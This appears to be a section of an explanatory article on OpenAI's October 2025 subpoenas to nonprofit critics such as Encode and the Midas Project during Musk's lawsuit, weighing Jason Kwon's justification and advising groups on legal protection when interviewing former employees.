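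### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used discovery in Musk's case to demand records from its nonprofit critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven groups had received subpoenas. Encode was one of them, and a sheriff's deputy also served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees of the company.

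Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of litigation. He said Encode had joined the case on Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He denied that the company was punishing Encode for supporting SB 53.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable on Encode's funding, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill, and it is weaker for groups that had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had criticised the Right to Warn letter, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

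Former employees have reason to worry about such requests even if they never testify. A company that obtained a group's messages could learn which of them had talked to the group and check what they said against their contracts. Groups can object that a request is too broad or would violate their members' freedom of association, but they may not win. Calvin said Encode had refused to hand over the documents. Before interviewing a former insider, a group should ask a lawyer how to conduct it, because notes that a lawyer prepares for expected litigation are better protected from disclosure than a campaigner's emails. The group also shouldn't promise confidentiality that a judge could override, and once it expects a subpoena, it has to preserve any relevant notes it has.
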